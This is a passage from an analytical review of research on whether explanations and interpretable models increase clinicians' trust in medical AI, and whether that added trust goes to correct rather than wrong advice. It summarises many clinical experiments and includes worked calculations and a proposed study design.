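Doctors rarely see a faithfulness score in practice, so they may reasonably judge an explanation by its plausibility instead. In the pneumonia example, an implausible map was strong evidence that something was wrong, even though the method that produced it was unreliable. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues argue that an explanation that is right only half the time can still be a helpful suggestion when a clinician knows little about a patient.

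Data scientists also fall back on plausibility, so it would be unfair to expect more of doctors with patients waiting. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In about a third of cases, they chose the one that better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness to resolve them.

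However, plausibility loses its value as evidence if developers choose explanations because they are plausible. A company might try several heatmap methods and keep the one that doctors like best. If that method highlighted the lung for 95% of faulty networks and 95% of sound ones, a doctor who estimated a 20% chance of a fault before seeing a plausible map should still estimate 20% afterwards. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because users want to understand a decision rather than be persuaded that it is correct.

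The developer or the hospital's data team is better placed to test faithfulness before doctors see any explanations. They can scramble the network's weights, as Arun and colleagues did, or plant a known shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and check whether the explanations change as they should. Doctors could then concentrate on judging whether the model's use of each feature makes medical sense, for which they are much better qualified.

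## Whether clinicians trust interpretable models more

Clinicians say they would trust a model more if they could see that its reasoning made medical sense. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians AI advice with and without an explanation and measuring the difference. Most studies find that explanations increase the trust clinicians report. It is less clear how explanations affect what clinicians do. Very few studies used a model that clinicians could read in full.

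### How researchers measure trust

The usual tool is a questionnaire. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, used the Trust in Automation scale. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of the statements are negative, so the researchers subtract those ratings from 8 before averaging:

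T = [ Σ positive ratings + Σ (8 − negative rating) ] / 12

A doctor who gives 6 to all seven positive statements and 3 to all five negative ones scores (42 + 25) / 12, or 5.6.

Some researchers ask clinicians directly whether an explanation increases their trust. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read the same set of SHAP-based reports on heartbeats, and 11 agreed that the report "increases trust" in the prediction. Nobody rated the predictions without the reports, so the cardiologists were guessing how the reports affected their trust. Only nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

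Researchers can instead describe a tool and ask clinicians what they would do with its advice. This is closer to behaviour, but the answer depends on the decision as well as the tool. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* randomly assigned physicians to imagine using the same tool either to prescribe or to refer a patient. The prescribing group had less trust that the tool would give consistent recommendations for all patients, and said they would rely more on their own examination.

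Researchers can also observe behaviour directly, by checking whether advice changes a clinician's decision or timing how quickly she accepts it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked. Eye movements show whether a doctor has looked at an explanation, but not what she thinks of it.

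These measures can disagree even when each works properly. Suppose a doctor and a model give the same answer for 85 of 100 patients. In the other 15 cases, the doctor follows the model six times when she sees only its answer and nine times when she also sees an explanation. The explanation makes her 50% more likely to defer to the model when they disagree, which might show up clearly in a questionnaire, but it changes only three of her 100 decisions. A study with ten patients per doctor could easily miss that difference.

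An explanation can also change a decision without changing trust, by drawing attention to something the doctor had overlooked. How quickly a doctor accepts advice is also an ambiguous sign of trust, because explanations take time to read. A doctor who checks a model's reasons and comes to trust it more may accept its advice more slowly than one who glances at the answer.

A doctor may be confident in her diagnosis because the case is easy, not because she trusts the model, yet some researchers treat her confidence as a sign of trust. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* avoids some of this confusion by asking separately about trust in the model, understanding of the model, understanding of the explanation, and influence on the decision.

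### What two reviews found

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found ten studies that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust in AI.

| Effect on trust | Studies | Participants in each study |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 5 | 295, 86, 31, 10, and one unreported number |
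| No effect | 3 | 223, 13 and 2 |
| Depended on the explanation | 2 | 41 and 24 |

The review's abstract gives these same counts but refers to a "majority" of studies when it describes the potential of explanations to increase trust. Its conclusion also says that a majority found an increase, but exactly half did. The study with two physicians provides little evidence that explanations have no effect, and elsewhere the review says that study reached no conclusion. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated every study at moderate or higher risk of bias.

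All five positive results come from clinicians' self-reports. The largest of these studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, and those who found AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use AI. Explanations may build trust, but a doctor who already likes AI might rate both its explainability and its trustworthiness highly. In a study of pathologists, about 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed.

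In the experiment with 223 physicians, who saw chest X-rays with or without marks showing what the advice referred to, the marks had little or no effect on trust. They helped emergency and internal medicine physicians make more accurate diagnoses, but did not clearly help radiologists. Neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses. A mark shows a non-specialist where to look, which is useful whether or not she trusts the source.

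Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found far more research. They reviewed 51 studies, 23 of them from 2025, and sorted the findings by what the researchers measured.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
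| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trust increased in 24 of 33 assessments (73%), a much more favourable result than in the earlier review. But this count gives a study of five clinicians the same weight as one of 97, and the median study had only ten. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they were small. They also classified 20 of the 51 as descriptive: clinicians rated explanations without a formal comparison, so a high trust rating can't show that trust increased. The survey of 97 clinicians, for instance, reported high trust in heatmaps but could not show that the heatmaps caused it.

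Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias, and these are less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail had no significant effect on their trust and made their diagnoses less accurate. In another, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance.

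The strongest trial that measured trust itself assigned 118 people at random to see one of three kinds of explanation. One kind was counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. People who saw these reported more trust than those who saw either of two kinds of heatmap. The participants were not experts, so the result may not apply to doctors.

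Studies that find no effect can also be weak. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in trust, but it lists rushed questionnaires among its limitations. It argues that some health professionals need a lot of time to understand a model well enough to trust it.

Three small studies of prostate scans in Ud Din and colleagues' review come closer to testing the effect of medical plausibility. Ten radiologists trusted a model less after seeing heatmaps that marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that such explanations did not help radiologists detect lesions. When seven radiologists used an interactive tool that explained its assessments through clinical concepts, they understood and trusted it more and scored the scans more accurately. The studies differed in other ways, so the concepts may not fully account for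 the better results. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that radiologists care about what an explanation contains.

Only four of the 51 studies used an intrinsic method, where the model is built to be understandable. Most of the rest added heatmaps or similar explanations to a black box. Both reviews are therefore mainly about whether clinicians trust predictions more when given explanations, rather than whether they trust interpretable models more.

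### Surveys and experiments closer to the question

Diprose and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 physicians about an imaginary machine-learning tool that estimates a patient's risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and recommends an action, such as discharging the patient. According to *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, the researchers asked whether physicians understood the output, whether they could explain it to a patient, and what they would do. They used physicians' answers to the last question as a proxy for trust.

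*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that trust was associated with both understanding the tool and being able to explain it. This fits what clinicians say about needing to justify their decisions. But understanding a model could also lead a physician to reject it, for example because it treats asthma as protective.

The survey also found that 88% of physicians preferred explainable AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* notes that the question did not ask them to give up any accuracy in return. Members of the public in the paper's two citizens' juries did have to weigh accuracy against explainability, and their answers were very different from the physicians'. Physicians might also have answered differently if explainability had meant less accuracy, although they have more reason than the public to want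 explanations because they are accountable for the decision.

Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of explanation with 41 physicians and pharmacists who often used decision support. Participants considered AI recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions with either no explanation or one of the four: a local explanation, a global explanation of the model's logic, similar patients, or a description of what would have changed the recommendation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the study in detail.

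The kind of explanation affected trust, but the global explanation was not the most trusted. Participants found the similar patients and the description of what would change the recommendation easiest to understand. They did not see any of the four versions as more technically competent than the others. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

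Participants skipped explanations that were long or repetitive, and several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand. Whole-model views usually contain more information than an explanation of one prediction, so clinicians may skip them too, and a view they haven't read can't give them a reason to trust the model. An earlier study by the same team, with 24 participants, found that some clinicians used explanations only to confirm what they already thought. For them, an explanation that agrees with medical knowledge may increase trust mainly because it agrees with their own first impression.

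In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians judged a readable model alongside explanations of a black-box model. Both models predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. The readable model was a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how variables depend on one another, and the explanations were SHAP values and small decision trees. According to the paper, comparing such different things introduces some bias. The study measured how understandable and useful the clinicians found each one, so even a clear preference would not have shown which model they trusted more.

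### Local explanations and a prototype image

The largest direct comparison of "local" and "global" explanations took place in 2022. Researchers showed 220 US physicians eight chest X-rays each, along with advice that supposedly came from an AI tool that performed as well as an expert. The physicians included 132 radiologists, and most of the 220 were still in training. Each physician received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

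Half the study's design concerned how the advice was explained. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was a box drawn around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Others saw what the researchers called a global explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own, with a note that the tool had found the two similar.

| Advice | Explanation | Physicians' accuracy | Average time spent on the advice |
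|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Typical X-ray | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box on the X-ray | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Typical X-ray | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw a box made more accurate diagnoses than those who did not. When the advice was wrong, both groups did very badly, and the small difference in accuracy between them could easily be due to chance. With two cases per physician, this was a weak test.

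The researchers also measured how quickly each physician's diagnosis moved towards the advice or away from it. Quick agreement gave a high positive score, quick disagreement gave a negative one, and slower decisions gave a score nearer zero. Physicians accepted both right and wrong advice faster when it came with a box. The researchers see this as trust without checking, which is a reasonable worry, but a box also takes less time to inspect than a second X-ray. Because accuracy with wrong advice was similar in both groups, much of the difference in scores probably came from speed.

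The kind of explanation made no clear difference to how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Researchers relying only on a questionnaire could therefore have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well.

The gain in accuracy may not reflect trust either. It shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7 without two of the eight cases, a broken rib and a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach has moved up into the chest. Physicians who received correct advice identified the broken rib 64% of the time with a box and 46% with a typical X-ray. A box shows a doctor where the rib is broken, so she may accept the diagnosis because she can see the fracture herself.

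This experiment doesn't show that doctors trust a model less when they can see all of it. A typical X-ray of pneumonia is a global explanation only in the sense that it illustrates what the tool supposedly looks for in that diagnosis. It doesn't show which features a model uses, how it weighs them, or what it would do with another patient. Every physician saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either increased trust compared with no explanation. Radiologists created the explanations by hand, so even the boxes were not evidence of how a real model works.

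The format of an explanation can affect trust as much as its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, in experiments with medical students and the general public. Participants reported more trust in Occlusion-1, but when the researchers took format into account, only its text version beat the SHAP charts, which suggests that people mostly preferred text. Clinicians may have similar trouble with charts. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* found that they did not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation. A doctor who trusts a model less after seeing a SHAP chart may dislike the model's reasoning or may not understand the chart.

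### When doctors reject what they see

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, which explains its predictions in much more detail than a single chart does. It predicts the risk of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis and the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. A doctor can follow the predicted risk from visit to visit, see how heavily the model weighted each feature, and compare the patient with others. A language model adds a written summary.

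Sixteen clinicians at hospitals in China each assessed ten real, anonymised patients, five with AICare and five with only the records. The cases included some that the model got wrong. The clinicians rated their trust in AICare at 5.18 out of 7 on average, but the study didn't compare it with another AI system, so the score can't show that seeing the model's reasoning increased their trust.

Clinicians in the study did become more confident in their own assessments, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% among the eight clinicians whose results the researchers could compare. A difference that size could easily be chance in such a small group, so the study can't show whether the added confidence was justified.

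The interviews provide the closest evidence on whether agreement with medical knowledge affects trust. Clinicians compared the model's reasons with what they knew and trusted it more when the two matched. One obstetrician said that the features the model treated as important had to fit medical logic. Clinicians also welcomed some surprises. A kidney doctor who usually watched albumin and potassium noticed that the model emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium in the blood. She said this had "opened up my thinking" and that she would check the literature.

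Other surprises made clinicians trust the model less. A chief physician distrusted it when it prioritized cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a situation where she thought this contradicted conventional knowledge. A nurse doubted that uric acid was as important as the model suggested. In another case, the written summary mentioned a digestive disease that was not in the patient's record. The chief physician who noticed this said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

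The digestive disease was a mistake in the summary, and the doctor was right to reject it. Her complaint about cystatin C is harder to judge, because nobody tested whether the feature improved predictions for these patients. If it did, she lost trust in the model for a bad reason, but if the model had picked up a quirk of the hospital's records, she was right to be suspicious. In either case, her reaction shows that seeing a model's reasoning can reduce a doctor's trust in it.

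AICare's importance scores did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, so a feature that moved the prediction in the wrong direction could still look reasonable in the list. Doctors could compare a patient's results with the predicted risk over time, which might reveal an odd pattern.

Trust also varied between the groups. The three obstetricians rated their trust in AICare at 4.42 on average, compared with 5.54 among the eight clinicians in one of the kidney departments. The premature birth model had an AUC of 0.74, and the kidney model had 0.90. Perhaps the obstetricians noticed that their model was less accurate. One of them also thought its written advice fit poorly with clinical practice, though another liked it as a quick summary. Three obstetricians are too few to tell what lowered their average.

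### Guidelines that an AI system looks up

A language model can also show that its answer agrees with medical knowledge by looking up a guideline and citing it. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested whether this increases trust. They used two versions of OpenAI's o3. One could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and it showed these steps to the reader. The other reasoned without tools. They also included GPT-4o, an older model that answered without reasoning first.

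One of their examples concerns a young woman with a very fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. The version with tools initially did the same, then identified the asthma and searched for guidance. It found a guideline warning that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of such patients, and changed its recommendation to verapamil, which was the reference answer.

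Three physicians reviewed 315 cases of this kind without knowing which model had produced which answer. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84.1% of cases. They also ranked the three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put this version first 48.9% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the version without tools and 19.0% for GPT-4o. When they preferred its reasoning, the main reason they gave most often was that it cited literature or guidelines (45% of these cases). When they rejected its reasoning, the most common reason was that it was circular.

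This is good evidence that these physicians liked verifiable sources, but it does not isolate the effect of seeing them. The version with tools was also right more often (34.9% of cases, compared with about 22% without tools), so physicians may have preferred it partly because its answers were better. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show physicians the same answers with and without the searches and citations.

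The rankings followed correctness to some extent. Physicians gave first place to about 95% of the correct answers from the version with tools and to 23.9% of its wrong ones. Yan and colleagues count ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance. That may be too harsh, because a physician had to rank one of the three answers first even if she would use none of them. Ranking a correct answer first also doesn't prove that she would follow it with a real patient.

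A guideline on the screen is also weaker evidence about the model than a readable curve. A doctor can open the guideline and check what it recommends, which is an advantage over unsupported reasoning. But Yan and colleagues acknowledge that doctors can't see how the system decides when to search and which source to follow. The physicians judged one recommendation at a time, so they were mostly trusting the individual answer.

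### An experiment on agreement alone

None of these studies varied how well a whole model agrees with medical knowledge while keeping its accuracy fixed. Han and colleagues came close. They told doctors that every model was 97% accurate and varied whether the highlighted area made sense, but each highlight explained only one image. Vallon and colleagues used two survival models with the same AUC, only one of which was built to follow clinicians' expectations, but they asked clinicians which prediction was better for each patient, not how much they trusted each model.

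A direct test could use a similar pair of additive models that predict equally well. One would have curves that doctors recognise as sensible, and the other would have a feature or two working in the wrong direction. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to one of four groups.

| | Clinicians see only predictions | Clinicians also see the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible model | Group A | Group B |
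| Model with reversed features | Group C | Group D |

Group B should trust its model more than group A does, whether trust depends on seeing the model or on agreeing with it. Group D should trust its model more than group C does if seeing the model is enough to increase trust, but less if trust depends on agreement. The AICare interviews make the second result seem more likely. A difference in trust between groups A and C would mean that clinicians could detect the fault from the predictions alone.

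The clinicians would have to read the curves, so a short test of whether they understand them would be essential. Researchers would also need to record decisions in cases where the doctor and the model disagree, since a questionnaire might miss a change in behaviour or indicate one that never happens. Both models should give the same predictions for the test patients wherever possible, so that differences in how clinicians respond can be attributed to the curves.

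Such an experiment would need to be much larger than most of those in Ud Din and colleagues' review. Trust scores in the AICare study had a standard deviation of 0.78. If scores vary as much in the new experiment, it would need about 40 clinicians per group, or 160 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups.

It would also measure only clinicians' initial trust. Five of the 15 cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* stressed that trust develops slowly through continued use, and that explanations can help this process but not replace it. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether their trust became better matched to a model's performance or whether they stopped reading the explanations.

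## Whether added trust follows correct advice

A doctor who trusts a model more after seeing its reasons is better off only if the extra trust goes to correct predictions. Her trust is warranted if she follows correct advice more often than incorrect advice, and an explanation helps if it widens that gap.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Suppose a model advises on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Without an explanation, doctors accept 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 85% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

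| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Gap between the acceptance rates | 30 points | 15 points |
| Share of accepted advice that is right | 87.5% | 82.9% |

When advice comes with an explanation, doctors accept 12 more pieces of correct advice and 6 more pieces of wrong advice. Although the increase is larger for correct advice, they have become worse at telling the two apart. The explanation has mostly made them more willing to accept advice, whether it is correct or wrong.

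If each decision is a yes or no, a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision, and the number of correct decisions rises from 68 to 74. A doctor who accepted all the advice would get 80 right without using any judgement. A hospital may reasonably care more about correct decisions than about warranted trust, but then it has to consider what purpose the doctor's check serves.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the model's accuracy and on the harm of each kind of error. Per patient, the net benefit of the explanation is

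a × Δr × B − (1 − a) × Δw × H

where a is the model's accuracy, Δr and Δw are the rises in acceptance of right and wrong advice, B is the benefit of accepting one more piece of right advice, and H is the harm of accepting one more piece of wrong advice. In the example, Δr is 0.15 and Δw is 0.30. If doctors' acceptance rates stayed the same for models of different accuracy, the results would be as follows.

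| Model's accuracy | Extra right advice accepted per 100 | Extra wrong advice accepted per 100 | Explanation does net harm if H is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 12 | 0.75 × B |
| 80% | 12 | 6 | 2 × B |
| 90% | 13.5 | 3 | 4.5 × B |

If a model advises sending a pneumonia patient home and the doctor wrongly accepts the advice, the patient may die. A doctor who wrongly rejects it keeps a fairly well person in hospital for a few days. Most people would consider the first mistake more than twice as bad, so at 80% accuracy this explanation would do harm. When the advice is to admit a patient, the harms are roughly reversed, and the same explanation might be worth showing. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking what happens when a model is wrong and who bears the consequences.

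Researchers need to measure acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separately measures how often people rely on the AI when they should and how often they keep their own correct answer. Someone who ignores the AI completely gets a perfect score for self-reliance and zero for using good advice. Some participants seem to have done something like this after noticing a model's systematic errors.

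In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an experiment much like the invented example. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time, and paid them more for accurate answers. Written explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

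Per 100 decisions, that is a gain of about 4.6 correct answers and a loss of about 1.3. The explanations did more good than harm unless each wrong answer caused by bad advice does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as each correct answer gained from good advice prevents. Khanna and colleagues also estimated how reliable the students thought the advice was from how far they shifted their answers. By this estimate, the students trusted explained advice slightly more when it was right (88% reliable) than when it was wrong (79%), but even 79% was higher than GPT-4o's record justified.

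Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the advice expressed uncertainty. They led to a loss of 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, compared with 3.1 when it named a single drug. The researchers think a fluent explanation removed the doubt students should have felt on seeing the percentages.

### Biased models and honest heatmaps

Khanna and colleagues' students read plausible medical arguments for wrong answers. A better test of clinicians' demand for sound features is whether they notice when a model's explanation shows that it is using the wrong ones.

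*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions.

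One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps accurately reflected this. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap that highlighted bones, whose low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Explanations like this, which are faithful but implausible, ought to be the best at exposing a fault.

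Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Predictions from | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps restored about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models, and even that gain may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect runs from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2. Even with a gain of 7.2 points, clinicians would have been less accurate than with no AI at all.

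Some later papers cite this experiment for a stronger claim than it supports. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors, and cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy when clinicians saw biased predictions with explanations. The experiment is good evidence that the heatmaps used as explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased predictions, but it isn't good evidence that the heatmaps harmed them, because accuracy fell further without the explanations.

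The study also doesn't show how clinicians would respond to a plainer warning. To notice the fault, they had to see that the colour lay over bone, work out that bone might be a proxy for age, and conclude that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. An additive model would show a large jump in predicted risk at age 80. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which was probably too few for them to notice a pattern across patients.

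If clinicians can't spot bad predictions, the software could hide them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. For the conditions where the model's predictions were likely to mislead them, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% after seeing the predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" partly restored their accuracy. But clinicians then left more patients untreated who needed treatment, especially if they had never used AI in their work. They seem to have taken the message as a hint that the patient didn't need treatment. The study also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no hospital could do.

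### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, including 195 psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation, which was wrong in a third of those cases. For one patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is less preferred for such patients and ranks lower in published guidelines.

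Five experts scored 24 drugs for each patient as a good (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. Clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. The loss from wrong advice was statistically significant, but the gain from right advice could be due to chance. This is a poor result by the test of warranted trust, because the advice affected clinicians' choices mainly when they should have ignored it. Clinicians were about as confident in their choices whether the advice was right or wrong.

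The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation, and clinicians' scores after wrong advice varied with the kind.

| Explanation of the wrong recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.327 |

With wrong advice and a list of features, clinicians scored 0.262, the only score significantly below the 0.357 they achieved alone. They scored 0.298 when wrong advice came with no explanation, and the difference between 0.262 and 0.298 could easily be chance, so these results don't show that listing features made wrong advice more harmful.

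The prescribing rules are the closest thing in the experiment to an explanation based on accepted medical knowledge. One rule, for example, is to favour a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A clinician could check whether the recommendation matched such a rule, which she can't do with a list of facts about the patient. The score was highest with these rules, as one would hope, but again the differences are too small to rely on.

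### Radiologists and GPT-4's reasoning

The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw either a single diagnosis from GPT-4 (now an old model), its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The only errors in the advice were GPT-4's own.

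Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this. The table covers cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong.

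| What radiologists saw | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists judged far better with the reasoning than with the list of five diagnoses, which apparently discouraged them from thinking of a sixth. In these cases, the reasoning made almost no difference compared with a bare diagnosis. Some of its advantage must have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. Its benefit was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this also removed many of the cases where advice mattered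 most.

The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain, because GPT-4 with reasoning was wrong about only four of the 20 cases, and 23 radiologists saw them. The experiment does show that an explanation does not necessarily make people gullible. These radiologists read nearly 200 words of argument for a wrong diagnosis and rejected it about 70% of the time.

### When the explanation conflicts with what a clinician knows

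Nagendran and colleagues list four steps a clinician must complete before an odd feature in a model's explanation can protect her from bad advice: she sees the advice, sees the explanation, notices that something in it is wrong or missing, and rejects the advice. Suppose she reads the explanation in 60% of the cases where the model is wrong, notices the odd feature in half of those, and rejects the advice 60% of the time when she notices it. The explanation would then lead her to reject only 18% of the model's wrong advice.

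Interviews published in 2025 show how the last two steps can fail. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children asked 15 clinicians and a machine-learning specialist about a fictional four-month-old on a ventilator who had trisomy 18, a serious genetic condition. A simulated model gave a 60% chance that the baby would manage without the breathing tube. The participants then saw seven displays explaining the model, and two of these contradicted each other about how much the trisomy affected the risk.

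Many participants did not notice the contradiction until the interviewer pointed it out. Some then doubted themselves and assumed that the model reflected something they didn't know. Others used their medical knowledge to reject the display that looked wrong, and began to question the model. Neither response was clearly linked to experience or technical knowledge, although nearly all those who worked in cardiac intensive care found the faulty display strange.

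Both responses can be reasonable. A doctor who knows that a model has done well on hundreds of similar babies has some reason to think she is missing something. The participants had been told about the model's testing, but felt they still didn't know how to interpret its prediction for this baby. When an explanation conflicts with a doctor's knowledge, either she or the model is wrong, and she needs other evidence to decide which.

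Participants also missed conflicts between the model and their clinical knowledge. A chart of important features did not show whether each one raised or lowered the baby's chances, so they often assumed the direction that fitted what they knew. A model that had learned the opposite effect for a feature, as the pneumonia models did with asthma, would have looked fine to them.

Clinicians can notice implausible features in an AI's explanation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that several of the 86 intensive care doctors who chose drug doses in its experiment later commented that the features listed by the AI made no physiological sense. But an implausible reason does not prove that the advice is wrong. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study still agreed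 with it 94% of the time. They would have made more mistakes if they had rejected every diagnosis that came with a bad argument.

Dangerous advice may be easier to recognise than a dangerous feature. Nagendran and colleagues put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, where an AI recommended doses for six patients with sepsis, including deliberately unsafe doses for two of them. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704) and mostly chose vasopressor doses well away from the unsafe ones. They paid the explanations little extra attention, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice, so the doctors caught the errors by knowing what a sensible dose looked like.

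### Expertise, time and training

Expertise should help, since experts know more and can check an explanation against that knowledge. In experiments on skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, experienced primary care doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than laypeople did. One of the researchers said in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that for less experienced users, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Yet HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the doctors did best with the prediction alone, which seems to conflict with Spitzer and colleagues' result for radiologists.

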